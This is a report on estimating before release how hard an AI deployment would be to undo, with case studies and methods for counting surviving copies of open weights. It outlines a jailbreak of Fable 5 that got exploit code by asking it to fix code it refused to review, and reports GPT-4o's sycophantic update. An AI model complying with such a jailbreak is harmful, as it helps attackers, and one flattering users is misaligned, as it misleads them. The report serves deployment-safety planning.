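# Measuring How Hard an AI Deployment Would Be to Undo, Before Release

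## What it means to undo an AI deployment

Deploying an AI model means putting it where people or other software can use it: inside a chat service, behind an interface that other firms build on, or on a website where anyone can download it. Developers test their models first, but *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response framework for AI companies, gives several reasons why tests miss problems. Nobody can try every use of a general-purpose model in advance, some faults appear only when the model interacts with other systems or hostile users, and outsiders keep finding ways to make a model do more than it could on release day. So before release, a developer also needs to work out what it could take back if something went wrong, how fast, and what would remain.

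In this report, undoing a deployment covers three tasks. Withdrawal means ending access to the model, for everyone or for some users. Ending dependence means enabling the people and systems that rely on the model to function without it. Effect reversal means repairing damage the model has already caused. A developer can complete a withdrawal in minutes without making any progress on the other two tasks.

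In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools as well as write text) to handle complaints by emailing customers and editing their account records. On Monday the agent starts wrongly telling customers that their warranties have expired, and it changes the records to match. The first angry replies arrive that afternoon. On Wednesday a manager reads them, and the developer cuts the agent off from the model within a minute. The withdrawal works completely, but the reversal time is still two days, because it runs from the first sign of the fault to the end of the harmful use and so includes detection and decision as well as the shut-off.

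The retailer now has an inbox full of complaints and nobody to answer them. It moved its complaints staff to other jobs last year and wrote all its instructions and checks for this one model. Its complaints service is a downstream dependency, meaning a product, service or other model that stops working or changes when the original model goes away.

The emails are a harder problem, because customers have read them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, classes sending an email as irreversible because that software cannot restore the earlier state by itself. It classes a database change with a rollback function as reversible, but the retailer may still be unable to restore its account records exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of how far people can recover from agents' actions, sets three requirements for exact restoration: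 someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever makes the repair already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. If a repair shop has already turned a customer away because of a changed record, the retailer can no longer restore things exactly, however good its backups are.

Restoring a backup can also cause new damage. If a clerk corrected a customer's address on Tuesday, putting back Monday's copy of the record erases the correction. Waghmare and Sufi saw this in small trials with text files, where restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased a later writer's work. The retailer can only compensate the customer at the repair shop, by apologising and paying for the repair. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents that work with little supervision, recommends describing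 undo by its consequences, not by the command that performs it. For example, cancelling an agent's tool call does not remove the data the call has already copied.

A deployment can be technically easy to withdraw but still hard to undo because people depend on it. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, coded 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described work that depended on GPT-4o, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so these shares can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users. The reversal is better evidence than the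 percentages, because OpenAI restored the model even though the withdrawal had gone fine technically. People also complained about how OpenAI handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the same movement, has a separate theme for these complaints, which includes notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether replacements were ready.

A deployment is easier to undo early, before other products depend on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for significant dependencies to form. They worry that companies will be less willing to pull models built into many other products.

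### Who holds the weights

Whether a model can be withdrawn at all depends on who holds its weights, the trained numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so they can end access by refusing users' requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and it runs on the user's own machine or one the user rents. The developer receives no requests from these users, so it can't end their access this way.

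The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places access to AI models on a scale. It starts with models that outsiders cannot access, moves through chat applications, programming interfaces and interfaces that let customers adjust the model by further training (fine-tuning), and ends with downloadable weights, with or without the training code and data. A developer can withdraw any of these forms of access until it makes the weights downloadable. After that, the developer and the download sites can stop further downloads, but they cannot revoke the copies people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists this among the features that set open models apart. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional"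 because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, taking an open-weight model off the main download sites puts a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. The residual is whatever copies, uses or effects remain once withdrawal is complete. For a popular open-weight model, the residual may be most of what existed before withdrawal.

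A developer that loses custody of a model can no longer shut it off or see how people use it. It may therefore not learn of a fault, and reversal time starts to grow before anyone has made a decision. Repairs are also harder, because a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the users who install it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once.

Copies of a model's weights may exist in several places even if the public cannot download them. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to bind partner companies that hold the weights, in advance, to follow any decision to restrict or stop the model. Weights could also be stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but the report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

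A very large open model may be somewhat easier to contain than a small one that fits on a laptop. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI deployments run on cloud companies' computers, and that these companies could in principle detect and shut down a harmful use of an open model. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. Neither obstacle would stop a well-resourced actor with its own hardware, and at the frontier, Tse and colleagues worry most about well-resourced actors.

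Open weights make dependence on a model less of a problem, however, because a firm that holds its own copy can keep using it after the developer retires it. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, users who liked it could have kept running it or found someone to run it for them. Tse and colleagues count reduced reliance on a few closed providers among the benefits of openness. But when a model is harmful, it is dangerous that nobody can withdraw it.

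### Withdrawal by degrees

A developer can withdraw a model partly rather than completely. O'Brien and colleagues divide "deployment corrections", the restrictions a developer can impose on a model after release, into five kinds.

| Kind of correction | What the developer does | What users keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User-based restrictions | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list | Full use, for everyone still admitted |
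| Access frequency limits | Caps the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications | The same model at lower volume |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Shortens the text the model can take in at once, filters outputs, ends fine-tuning, trains away a dangerous ability, limits autonomy | The model without those features |
| Use case restrictions | Bans high-stakes applications, offers a narrower version, limits the tools the model may operate | The permitted uses |
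| Shutdown | Removes the model from the market, cuts power to its servers, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review | Nothing, unless a fallback exists |

A developer can combine these. In a hypothetical scenario from *Deployment corrections*, people discover that a higher hourly prompt limit lets them run agents continuously, and some use these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it approved beforehand, such as emergency services. Everyone keeps access to the model, but the dangerous use becomes much harder.

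Partial withdrawal is thus itself a form of reversibility. A developer that can cut off one user or one feature has more ways to undo a deployment than one that can only shut down the whole service. It is also more likely to act, because a small correction disrupts its customers less. O'Brien and colleagues offer their range of options partly to make developers more willing to act. Some corrections are themselves easier to reverse than others. A company can lift a cap on prompts the next day, but it cannot restore a model it has destroyed.

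The finer tools need preparation, above all some way of telling users apart. When a US directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, the company disabled both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), presumably because it could not sort its customers by nationality at a few hours' notice. A partial correction can also leave the fault in place for users who stay connected. In another of the invented scenarios, an automatic limit cuts off access to a malfunctioning model for everyone except a short list of essential users, who keep receiving wrong answers until the security team shuts the model down.

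Correcting an AI system does not change outputs that have already left it. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. If a user has already circulated a pathogen design that the model helped produce, containment has failed, but remediation can still prevent another such incident.

All of this assumes a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues state that these restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models. A licence may forbid high-stakes uses, but the developer cannot see when someone breaches it. The developer may also build in refusals to dangerous questions, but users can remove those refusals by fine-tuning.

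### Reversibility, severity and likelihood

How hard a release would be to undo is separate from how likely it is to go wrong and how bad the harm would be. Suppose the retailer's agent sends 50 wrong emails an hour. If someone stops it after one hour, it has misled 50 customers, and if someone stops it after two days, it has misled 2,400. The chance of the fault and the harm from each email are the same in both cases, and only the reversal time differs.

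Reversibility can be counted as part of severity, since a fault that runs longer does more harm in total, but there are practical reasons to treat the two separately. Tests on a model can show what it is able to do and how often it fails, but not whether a cloud partner holds a copy of the weights or whether a hospital has a fallback. A developer can also make a release easier to undo without changing the model, for instance by writing shutdown terms into its contracts or admitting fewer users at the start.

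Being able to withdraw a model is different from being able to undo its harm. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that transcribes a minority language, but there may never be a reason to. A hosted model that can help design a pathogen might be taken offline within an hour, but a single answer before then could have been enough to cause irreversible harm. Irreversibility alone therefore does not settle whether to release a model. A new open-weight model may add little to what people can already do with earlier ones, although the *International AI Safety Report* includes a warning that small additions over successive releases can add up to a large one.

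Tse and colleagues list difficulty of reversal, wide reach and frontier-level capability among the characteristics that contribute to risk. They argue that developers of open-weight models should set their pre-release capability triggers more conservatively, because no later control will reduce the risk. That seems right, but the opposite inference, that a release needs less testing if it is easy to withdraw, is much weaker. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat reversibility as a substitute for severity, because even an action that someone can later compensate for may hurt people first. O'Brien and colleagues fear that competition will tempt developers to release early and rely on later corrections.

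### Six quantities to measure

There have been attempts to put a number on reversibility. *Real Option AI* (2025), a study of how AI firms time their releases and patches, proposes a composite score. Its candidate ingredients include documented rollback and kill-switch systems, how far a firm can change one part of a product without disturbing the rest, and public wording such as "rolled back". These all concern the developer's own machinery. They leave out the copies in other hands, the customers who cannot easily leave and the emails people have already read. A fuller answer needs six quantities:

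- The time to withdraw the model, from the first sign of a fault to the end of the harmful use.
- The number of copies of the weights that are out of the developer's reach. This sets how much use can continue after an official shutdown.
- The systems that depend on the model, and how deeply each has built it in. This captures what a withdrawal would break.
- The switching cost, meaning what users and firms must spend in money, time or lost quality to move to another model or to none.
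- The speed of uptake, which governs how far copies, dependent systems and agents' actions pile up before anyone notices a fault.
- The irreversible actions that agents take with the model, which researchers sort into classes by how far anyone can restore or compensate the result. This captures the harm that stays after access has ended and every customer has moved on.

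## How long it takes to withdraw a hosted model

Shutting off a hosted model can be as simple as changing a setting on the developer's servers. The whole process takes longer, and it has five stages:

- **Detecting** runs from the first sign of a fault until someone responsible recognises it.
- **Deciding** runs until someone with the authority orders the withdrawal.
- **Switching off** runs until the developer's own servers refuse requests for the model.
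- **Reaching every platform** runs until the cloud companies, apps and resellers that offer the model have stopped too.
- **Restoring service** runs until customers have a working model again, either an older version or a repaired one.

Strictly speaking, reversal time ends with the fourth stage, because the harmful use has stopped by then. The time to restore service should still be counted, because customers have to wait through it and a developer that expects a long wait may hesitate to switch the model off. Sometimes one operation covers several stages, as when a developer replaces a faulty version with the previous one.

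### Recovery time in software engineering

Software teams already measure something similar. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google research programme that surveys these teams every year, asks about "failed deployment recovery time", the time a team takes to recover from a deployment that fails and needs immediate intervention. Until 2023 DORA asked about time to restore service, which also covered outages that no software change had caused, such as a data centre losing power.

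In DORA's 2024 survey, the best-performing 19% of respondents typically recovered in under an hour. Another 57% recovered within a day, and the slowest quarter took between a week and a month. The 2025 report dropped these performance groups, but about a fifth of its respondents still reported recovering in under an hour.

These figures give a rough idea of what a competent team can do, but they apply poorly to AI models. They are self-reported estimates of usual performance, and each covers the whole recovery, so they don't distinguish a team that is slow to notice faults from one that is slow to fix them. Ordinary software also tends to fail visibly, with a crash or an error message, while a model that gives bad advice returns its answer normally and triggers no alarm.

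News reports of withdrawn AI features have a similar problem. Stan reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (2026) that Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after one day and Meta withdrew a photo tool from Instagram after a week. Those times run from launch to removal, so they don't show how long each company took to detect a problem, decide to withdraw the feature and switch it off.

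### Rolling back GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a day-by-day account.

The update started going out on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff quickly reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing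 new faults.

Counting from Friday, detection took about two days, the decision took a few hours, and the switch took one more day. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. None of its pre-deployment evaluations specifically tested for sycophancy. If the testers' remarks count as the first sign of the fault, detection took much longer than two days.

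The other conditions in this case were close to ideal. OpenAI still had the earlier version, and it ran under the same name in the same product, so nobody had to rewrite anything or move to a different service. Switching will be harder for most customers of a withdrawn model.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent out a small configuration file that made Windows machines crash. CrowdStrike's later root cause analysis found that they crashed because the new file used a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after sending it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024).

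That might look like excellent performance on the DORA measure, but the machines that had already crashed could not recover by themselves. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could fetch the corrected file. Someone had to start each machine in safe mode and delete the bad file, and if the disk was encrypted they needed a recovery key first. Microsoft estimated that the fault hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows sensors were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the fault. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days.

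A hosted model doesn't leave a file on its customers' computers, so switching it off can't cause this failure. Customers can still be left with the repair work, though. A developer can cut off a model for hundreds of firms at once, but each firm that has written the model's name into its programs has to change them itself.

CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at the same time. Afterwards it promised to release such files in stages, starting with a small group. A staged release doesn't speed up a withdrawal, but it leaves fewer machines to repair.

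### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Total Recall*, an analysis of the episode by the advisory firm Forrester, credits the details to security specialist Katie Moussouris. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems, but it complied when asked to fix the code, in a manual process with several steps. According to Anthropic, the technique led the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

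After the US government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's posts don't give the date of Amazon's discovery, so the time spent detecting can't be separated from the time spent deciding. Together, the two stages took at most about three days of public use.

Anthropic did not agree that there was a serious fault. It later ran the same tests on other models, and all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. There may also have been some bargaining first, since *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Measuring reversal time requires agreement on what counts as the first sign of a fault, and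 here the developer and the government disagreed.

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. A user's location or billing address does not reveal their citizenship. Anthropic wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Forrester points out that a narrower cut-off would have required citizenship details for subscribers and for the employees of business customers. Companies that host or resell the models would have had to apply the same rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, tells AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need such controls.

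### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic's status page shows when the company announced the suspension, but Fable 5 was still answering at that point. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice kept by an outage-tracking service, gives the time as 00:50 UTC on 13 June, or 8:50pm Eastern on 12 June. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it failed.

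Notices from other companies cover the rest of the night. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) preserves one from Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway forwards customers' requests to AI models.

| US Eastern time | What happened | Time since the directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5:21pm, 12 June | Anthropic received the directive | 0 |
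| 8:50pm | Anthropic posted the suspension on its status page | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01pm | Willison could still use Fable 5 in the chat app and in Anthropic's coding tool | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26pm | AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:57pm | Willison's script got its last answer | 4 h 36 min |
| 9:59pm | Willison's script got an error | 4 h 38 min |
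| 4:25am, 13 June | Netlify reported that requests to Fable 5 were failing | 11 h 4 min |

The best estimate of the time from order to shut-off is therefore about four hours and 40 minutes. It comes from one person's account, and Anthropic may have cut off other users earlier or later. It is still more reliable than the status page, which reported the shut-off 69 minutes before Willison saw it. Netlify's notice came more than six hours late, and Netlify marked it as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the suspension ended. Sending test requests from outside the company would be a better way to time a withdrawal than relying on these notices.

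Willison received a "not found" error with a message to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Programs often retry after a short wait when they get an error, which is sensible when a server is overloaded. tokenmixai (2026), in *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, warns against retrying when a model is suspended. A program that keeps retrying wastes time and never reaches the model that would work.

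Willison's script started a new request each time, so it can't show what happened to long tasks already running at 9:59pm, and Anthropic's two posts about the suspension don't describe this. In products built on Fable 5, the effect of the suspension depended on the product's maker. Notion, a workplace app, removed Fable 5 from its users' personal agents and moved custom agents that relied on it to Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

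Moving everyone to a fallback can cause a second fault if the fallback can't handle the extra traffic. IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 starting at 10:03pm Eastern, four minutes after Willison lost access, and IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists their duration as 12 minutes. The timing could be a coincidence, since Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier that week, and neither page gives a cause.

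### Getting Fable 5 back

Restoring the models took far longer than switching them off. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. This partial return was possible because the government and Anthropic could work from a list of approved organisations instead of checking the nationality of every member of the public. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, about 18 and a half days after switching it off.

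In the meantime, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The 18 days therefore included both engineering and negotiation, but the published accounts don't give a breakdown. Firms planning around the model had little information at the time about when it would return. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* quotes a notice from the hosting company Vercel that it did not "know if or when access to the model will be restored".

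Customers who reached the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer. Anthropic promised to re-enable those platforms "as quickly as possible" and did not explain the delay. The AWS notice suggests that AWS controlled access on its own platform, since Anthropic had to ask it to revoke access on 12 June. AWS would have had to act again to restore the model, which may explain the delay.

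The restored Fable 5 also differed somewhat from the original. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

It is hard to tell how much this changed ordinary work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. After the return, the blogger rentierdigital logged 42 requests over four days and found that a model other than Fable 5 had answered 29 of them. These numbers are not comparable because one counts sessions and the other counts requests. The blogger's work also included auditing a web service and handling logins, which a security classifier is likely to flag, and his writing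 and planning sessions never triggered it. According to Anthropic's help page, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, a conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back, so one block could account for many of the 29 answers.

Anthropic also changed the terms of access. It included Fable 5 in most paid plans for up to half of a user's weekly limit through 7 July, after which subscribers would have to buy credits. It extended the date to 12 July after a backlash, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Anthropic chose to make these changes, and they had nothing to do with the fault. But a customer whose access was restored could find that the model declined more of their work and soon cost extra.

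### How much customers suffered

Forrester thinks the suspension is unlikely to have done substantial harm to business users. Fable 5 was only days old, and although many organisations had been testing it, most had not yet built it into their products. Anthropic's requirement that customer data for Fable 5 be retained for 30 days may also have kept some away. Anthropic admitted in its June statement that this policy had real downsides with customers.

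tokenmixai argues that the costs were real. If one developer spends two hours changing a program to use another model, that already costs far more than the difference in price between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. A product that sends 1,000 tasks a day to Fable 5 first will look broken even though Opus 4.8 is available. These are worked examples, though, and not measured losses, and the author discloses a job at a company that sells software for switching between models. Forrester doesn't give any measurements either.

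Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that measures how many people could use it, not how many relied on it in the first three days. A few users did become attached to it quickly. One wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, of being "hooked" on using Fable 5 for design work, and expected losing it on 12 July to be rough. That comment was about the end of subscription access and came after the model's return, when people had had more time with it.

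Forrester's view is more convincing for the average business in June, and it also limits what we can learn from the case. As with Tay and Galactica, the withdrawal came before customers had time to depend on the model, so it tested little beyond the shut-off. The #Keep4o protests, by contrast, came after people had used GPT-4o for more than a year. Forrester warns that the next suspension may not come so soon after a launch.

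### What a developer can rehearse before release

Switching off the model is the easiest stage to rehearse. Before launch, a developer can give test accounts access to the new model, order a shut-off without warning the engineers, and record when each service last answered successfully. A drill would also show how long the technical work takes. In the Fable 5 case, nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the four hours and 38 minutes was spent on the shut-off itself rather than on reading the order and choosing a response.

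Cloud partners can join the same drill. A gateway such as Netlify's stops working when the developer's servers refuse its requests, so the developer only needs to warn its operator. AWS had to cut off access itself, and the developer needs to know how long each company like that takes. Partial withdrawals, such as cutting off one country or one group of customers, need their own drills. The developer has to choose the categories in advance, and preparing to block by country would not have been enough on 12 June, when the order was about nationality.

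A company can rehearse only part of the decision to withdraw a model. It can settle who may order a shut-off at a weekend, run exercises with invented faults, and agree on what counts as serious. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for scoring jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could shorten arguments like the one in June, but it wouldn't let a developer rehearse a government's decision.

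Detection time is harder to predict. A developer can plant a known fault in a test version and measure how long its monitoring takes to catch it, but the result is little help in predicting how long it would take to catch a fault nobody has thought of. OpenAI could have planted sycophancy in a test model only if it had already been worried about sycophancy. Past incidents can provide a rough range, but it is weakly supported because few cases are public and faults that nobody noticed are missing from the record.

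The time needed to restore service depends on whether the developer switches to an earlier version or repairs the withdrawn model. If an earlier version is ready, the developer can practise the switch and check that the fallback can carry the full load. OpenAI's 24 hours is a reasonable reference point for a service of that size. If the withdrawn model has to be repaired, the time depends on a fault that nobody has found yet, and possibly on a regulator's approval, so nobody could have estimated the 18 days from a drill before 9 June.

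A pre-release estimate should give times, measured in drills, for switching the model off on each named platform and for returning to a named earlier version. It can give only a range for the time needed to detect a fault and decide to withdraw the model, and it should state which kinds of fault that range covers. The developer should repeat the drills as use grows, because a fallback that can handle demand in the first week may be overloaded when millions of people need it at the same time.

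## Counting copies of the weights, and how far recalls reach

A developer can rehearse a shut-off on its own servers and with its cloud partners, but not on copies of the weights it doesn't control. Before release, it needs to estimate how many of those copies will exist and whether a recall would reach any of them.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to restrict the open release of the most capable models, contrasts hosted models with downloaded copies, which the developer cannot control. There are several cases in between, so the table ranks five places where weights can be stored, from easiest to hardest for the developer to reach.

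| Where the weights sit | How the developer can end use | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own servers | Refuses requests for the model | Copies that an intruder or employee took |
| Cloud partners' servers | Tells the partner to stop, under a contract | Copies with a partner that acts late or keeps a backup |
| Devices with an update channel, such as phones | Sends an update that deletes or replaces the model | Devices that are offline or whose owners block updates |
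| Licensed copies on customers' own machines | Ends the licence and tells the customer to delete the files | Copies that a customer keeps without saying so |
| Public downloads | Asks the download site to remove the files | Every copy that people already have, and any they upload again |

The order of the third and fourth rows is debatable. An update can remove a model from a phone without the owner doing anything, while removing a licensed copy takes the customer's cooperation. But a developer with 50 licensed customers can call all of them in a day, whereas some phones will stay switched off for months. A developer can also design its software to stop working unless the software regularly contacts the developer's server. That works with honest customers, but anyone who can read the weight files can copy them and run them with software that skips the check.

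### The residual share

The residual share is the fraction of copies that would survive a withdrawal:

*Residual share = copies in use that the developer cannot reach ÷ all copies in use*

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are in use. The developer and its cloud partners run 20 of them, licensed customers run 180, and people who downloaded the model run 800. The developer orders a withdrawal. All 20 hosted copies stop, and licensed customers confirm that they have deleted 150 of their copies but never reply about the other 30. Those 30 and the 800 downloaded copies make the residual share 830 out of 1,000, or 83%.

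This treats all copies as equal, but a hosted copy might serve a million people and a copy on a laptop might serve one. If the 20 hosted copies handle 95% of requests, the withdrawal stops at least 95% of the use even though 83% of the copies survive. A developer should estimate both the share of copies and the share of use that a withdrawal would stop. The share of use matters more for a fault that harms ordinary users, such as bad medical advice. For deliberate misuse, the number of surviving copies matters more, and if the model could help someone make a weapon, even one may be unacceptable.

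The words "in use" are also a problem, because a count of copies running on the day of withdrawal misses any that someone has stored on a disk and could start up a year later.

### Download counts

A developer can count copies of a hosted or licensed model from its own records. For an open-weight model, the obvious source for a count is the download counter on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models.

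A model often consists of many files, so counting every file request would count the same download several times. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site therefore counts only requests for certain "query files". For many language models, the query file is a small configuration file that comes with the weights. The count then includes people who fetch only that file and don't have the model, and it may miss people who fetch only the weights. In a forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that the counter ignored direct downloads of a model but registered requests for a dummy configuration file.

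*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 open language models, found that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads can also inflate download counts, especially for small models. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the ordinary figures count repeat downloads by the same user separately. Publishers can get more detailed logs that show unique downloaders, but only as an add-on to an expensive plan.

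The same counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand note that a firm may download a model once and then run it across a large installation. Cloud companies may store their own copies, and some people download from other sites, such as ModelScope. The all-time totals aren't fully reliable either. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded them daily found that they sometimes went down, which a cumulative count should never do.

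Alibaba's Qwen models had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. They found that downloads correlate strongly with other usage data, so the counts are good enough to compare how popular two models are. But calculating the residual share requires an absolute number of copies. Downloads can overcount or undercount copies, and there is no standard way to correct for this.

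### Mirrors, compressed versions and file hashes

Another method is to count the places where people can get the model. These include mirrors, which are copies that someone else has uploaded, and quantised versions, which store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

The most detailed count of this kind is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It covers models on Hugging Face whose trained refusals someone has removed. 10a Labs found 17,727 candidates by keyword search and sorted them with GPT-5. It identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed repackagings, or about 2.4 for each original. The ratio varied widely, and other people had repackaged one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times. Three accounts made 52% of all the repackagings.

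About 30% of the search results were false hits, and 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgment. It counted repositories (the pages that hold a model's files), so the same weights in three formats count three times. It also left out ModelScope, private storage and direct transfers, so its count doesn't show how many copies exist in total.

Counts made for other purposes may leave out copies that matter here. Lambert and Brand exclude compressed re-uploads when they count models derived from other models, because including them would inflate the figures for fine-tuning, but someone estimating the residual needs to count them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, attributes about 4% of downloads to quantised models, so compressed versions can be numerous and still make up a small share of downloads.

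File hashes are more precise. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, whatever their names, and changing even one number in a file gives a completely different hash. A developer could publish the hashes of its weight files and search public sites for matches. This would find exact copies under false names, but it would miss every quantised or fine-tuned version. It can also miss an unchanged model that has been repackaged. For example, hyliu's *sd1.5backup* stores a backup of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, as a single 15.2 GB archive, whose hash would not match the hashes of the files inside it.

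Tse and colleagues describe techniques that could survive such changes. A developer can build a watermark into the text a model generates, or a fingerprint into the model itself, so people can trace modified versions back to the original. Both are harder to keep intact when users hold the weights. The developer can also watch publicly hosted versions and look for misuse patterns on comparable hosted models. Tse and colleagues say these indirect methods do not make up for what developers cannot see.

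All the public methods count the places where a new user can get the model, not the people who run it. They miss private copies on people's disks, so they give a lower bound on the residual.

### What happened when weights escaped or developers pulled them

In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but torrent users pass files directly between their computers, so there was no central site to close and no central count of downloads. The leak moved LLaMA from the fourth row of the table to the fifth, and Meta could not reverse that through its application process.

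In April 2024, Microsoft tried to withdraw a model much faster. Its researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The user amazingvince named one repository *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*, which a script looking for the exact original name would miss. The hosting company OctoAI also had a copy. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes Microsoft's withdrawal and still invites readers to try the model on OctoAI's site. These reports establish that copies survived, but they don't include a count.

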